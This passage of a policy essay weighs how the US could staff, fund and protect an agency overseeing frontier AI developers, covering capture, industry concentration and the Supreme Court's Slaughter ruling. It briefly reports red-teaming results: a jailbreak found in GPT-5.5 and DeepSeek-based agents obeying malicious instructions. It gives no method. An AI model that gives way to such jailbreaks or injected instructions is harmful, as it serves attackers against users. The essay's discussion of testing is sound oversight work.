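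$84 million is a small sum for the industry. Split equally among five developers, it comes to about $17 million each, less than 2 per cent of the $1 billion a year that Anthropic's June proposal used to identify a large developer. Compulsory fees like the NRC's could easily fund a serious testing agency. Congress would still have to approve the budget each year, as it does for the FDA. The annual spending law sets how much the FDA may collect in fees.

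### Guha and colleagues' warning

Six months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments weren't ready to run one. Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists based mostly at Stanford, warned that hurried rules could distract, fail or backfire. A few private companies knew most about the risks, and legislators depended on those companies for advice. The group therefore wanted the government to improve its own understanding before adopting demanding rules.

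Their full article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Even disclosure, the mildest of these, needs officials who know what to ask for and can tell whether the answers are true. A licensing agency must also set a standard, and Guha and colleagues thought it hard to write one for a model without knowing how it will be used. The agency must then supervise licence holders and catch anyone operating without a licence. Guha and colleagues added that licensing might protect companies already in the market, as Wheeler also argued.

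The article opens with a scare from 2010, when a company created a cell with a synthetic genome and commentators feared that amateurs would soon be making plagues at home, which didn't happen. It describes the same pattern in the alarm over chatbots and bioweapons, and shows that browsing Wikipedia turned up much the same pointers as a widely reported experiment with chatbots.

One false alarm is poor evidence about a different technology, and chatbots have improved enormously since 2023. But Guha and colleagues were right about the method, because a regulator needs to know how much a model adds to what people can already do. The trial with 153 novices later tried to measure this.

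Events since then support their diagnosis more than they support a pessimistic reading of it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the government had to set up a task force in a hurry. Weeks later, according to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and hospitals, still had no access to the model. So private companies still knew far more than the officials responsible for managing the danger.

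But Britain has shown that a government can acquire the expertise if it decides to. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which would make the budget of the British AI Security Institute around $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. Gadinis notes that the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, and published the result.

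Britain did this without matching Silicon Valley's salaries. The institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, close to the top of the main US federal pay scale. That pay is somewhat more competitive in Britain, where salaries are generally lower, but the comparison still suggests that CAISI's trouble is due as much to a small budget and unstable leadership as to federal pay.

The British institute has no power to license or block a model, and it depends on developers for access. Finding a jailbreak is also easier than deciding whether to grant a licence, because one successful attack proves that the safeguards can fail, while a licensing official must judge whether the failures nobody has found yet are acceptable. Guha and colleagues' argument is therefore still a reason not to give a new agency broad licensing power on its first day, but it is a weaker reason not to build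 the agency now.

### Few firms to watch, and few to work for

An agency with 100 examiners and five companies to oversee can assign 20 people to each. They can learn how the company works, who makes its decisions and which promises it tends to keep. FINRA has far too many member firms to staff its oversight this way.

A small number of companies also makes capture more likely. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often shape regulation to their own benefit. One reason is that each company has more at stake in a rule than each member of the public does. Suppose a safety rule is worth $1 billion a year to the American public and costs the industry $500 million. The benefit is about $3 a person, too little for most people to write to a senator about. If five companies share the cost, each loses $100 million and has good reason to spend $5 million on lobbyists. With 5,000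 companies, each loses $100,000 and may hope that the others will do the lobbying.

Job prospects, as well as money, can affect a regulator's independence. An FDA reviewer who wants to leave can choose among hundreds of drug companies, and she has never reviewed most of their products, but an examiner who specialises in frontier AI models has perhaps half a dozen obvious private employers, and she may have examined all of them. The AI agency would also want to recruit from those companies, since the ability to test frontier models has increasingly moved into the private sector, as Nguyen and colleagues observe.

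A regulator may also come to depend on the companies it oversees. If FINRA suspends one brokerage, its customers go to another, but if an AI agency suspends one of three leading developers, hospitals, banks and the government's own security agencies may lose a tool they rely on. In June, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic ended allied governments' access to Mythos.

That letter also illustrates how easy it is to bully a small industry. A president can call the heads of all the leading AI companies in an afternoon, and each has a lot to lose by refusing a request.

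Anthropic reported spending $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier. At that rate it would spend $6.4 million in a year, more than half of CAISI's budget, which shows how easily one company can afford more lobbyists than the government has testers. But lobbying figures alone can't show whether a company is capturing its regulator, and Anthropic was lobbying partly for binding rules on itself.

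Congress could make officials wait a year or two before joining a company they had examined, and rotate examiners as the NRC rotates its resident inspectors. Publishing test results may do more, because outside researchers can then notice if an agency has become too lenient, a safeguard CAISI has lost.

### The frontier in late 2026

How concentrated the industry looks depends on which companies are counted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Meta, Microsoft and xAI also train large models, so an agency would have about six American companies to watch.

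Some of the firms also have financial ties to one another. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and rent it computing power, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. If an agency relied on rivals to report each other's faults, some of them would profit from the success of the firms they were supposed to report. Investors do sometimes raise concerns, though, as Amazon's chief executive reportedly did about Fable 5.

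An American agency can't station inspectors at Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, or charge them fees. It can test the models they publish without permission, though it would need permission to test an unreleased American model. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions. NIST plans to use some of the requested increase in CAISI's budget for more work on Chinese models.

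The government can test a foreign model to learn what capabilities are coming, but testing doesn't let it stop the release. The small number of American companies therefore makes it much easier to supervise the most advanced work than to control who has capabilities that were the most advanced a year ago.

An agency needs more staff if it must watch every developer that can build a model with some dangerous ability than if it watches only the leading few. Suppose five developers can build such a model today and the number doubles each year, reaching 40 after three years. An agency with 100 examiners that watches only the leading five still has 20 for each. If it must watch all 40, it has two or three for each, and many of the developers may be abroad.

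### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

People who propose a commission like the NRC or the FCC usually want its decisions to be independent of the president. The heads of the FDA and the FAA never had much protection, because the president can dismiss them, but commissioners were supposed to be harder to remove.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed most of that difference. President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, had sued. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. It overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that the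 FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and the president must therefore control it.

Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* reads the decision as covering commissioners at any agency that exercises executive power. Roberts mentioned the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as possible exceptions, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The rule would almost certainly cover an agency that inspected AI companies and blocked their models.

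The NRC's founding law protects its commissioners from dismissal in nearly the same words as the FTC's, so the ruling undermines that protection too. The agency's independence was already shrinking. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* also points to a February 2025 order that put the agency's rulemaking under White House oversight. The FCC's law has never protected its commissioners from dismissal, though most people had assumed it did. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, told senators in December 2025 that the agency was not independent.

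Supporters of the ruling can argue that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for a decision as large as blocking a frontier model, and that they can't vote out a commissioner. But the president also hears from the companies. In May, a few phone calls from industry figures stopped the signing of a voluntary order, and a commissioner who can lose her job the same day would find it hard to resist a similar call.

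A commission still has some advantages over a single administrator. Its members debate and vote in public, and the Senate must confirm any replacement. But a president can weaken these advantages by dismissing the members of the other party, leaving their seats empty, and letting the remaining members keep working.

CAISI has even less protection, because no statute authorises it. Officials can rename it, give it new work or close it without asking Congress. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

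Under the ruling, Congress can still set an agency's duties, even though the president decides who runs it. The NRC's legal test for granting a licence still applies, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores the evidence. Congress could similarly require an AI agency to publish its test results by a fixed date. The president could dismiss the agency's head for publishing them, but the successor would have the same duty.
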